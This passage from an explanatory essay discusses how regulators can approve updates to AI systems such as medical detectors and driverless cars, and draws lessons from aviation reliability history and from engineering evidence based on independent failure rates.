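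These plans shorten the wait for permission, but they don't necessarily shorten the wait for evidence about outcomes. If a plan allows each update's cancer detection rate to be one percentage point lower than the previous version's, twelve updates could lower the rate from 95% to 83%. The plan should therefore also compare every update with the original version. A plan also cannot cover a fault that nobody anticipated, such as the one that Waymo's update introduced around school buses.

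### Decades of experience or better engineering

Aviation history partly supports the view that high reliability takes decades. Twin-engine airliners waited 32 years for the first extension of the 60-minute rule. But jet engines were replacing less reliable piston engines for much of that time, so the wait does not measure how long regulators needed to gather evidence. Once the FAA had a method, it took ten years to go from approving twins for 120-minute diversions to approving them immediately for 180 minutes. After long development and testing, automatic landing went from its first landings with passengers to use in fog in less than four years.

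Engineering evidence can replace most of the wait for a real-world record when a rare disaster requires several independent failures, each common enough to measure. The Boeing 777 met this condition, and its makers could also draw on decades of experience with similar engines. A driverless car could meet it in part, for instance if separate sensors and a simple emergency brake each had to fail before the car hit a pedestrian. When one learned model performs the whole task, there are no separate failure rates to multiply, so its maker still needs either a very long record of use or a new kind of evidence that regulators have not yet accepted.
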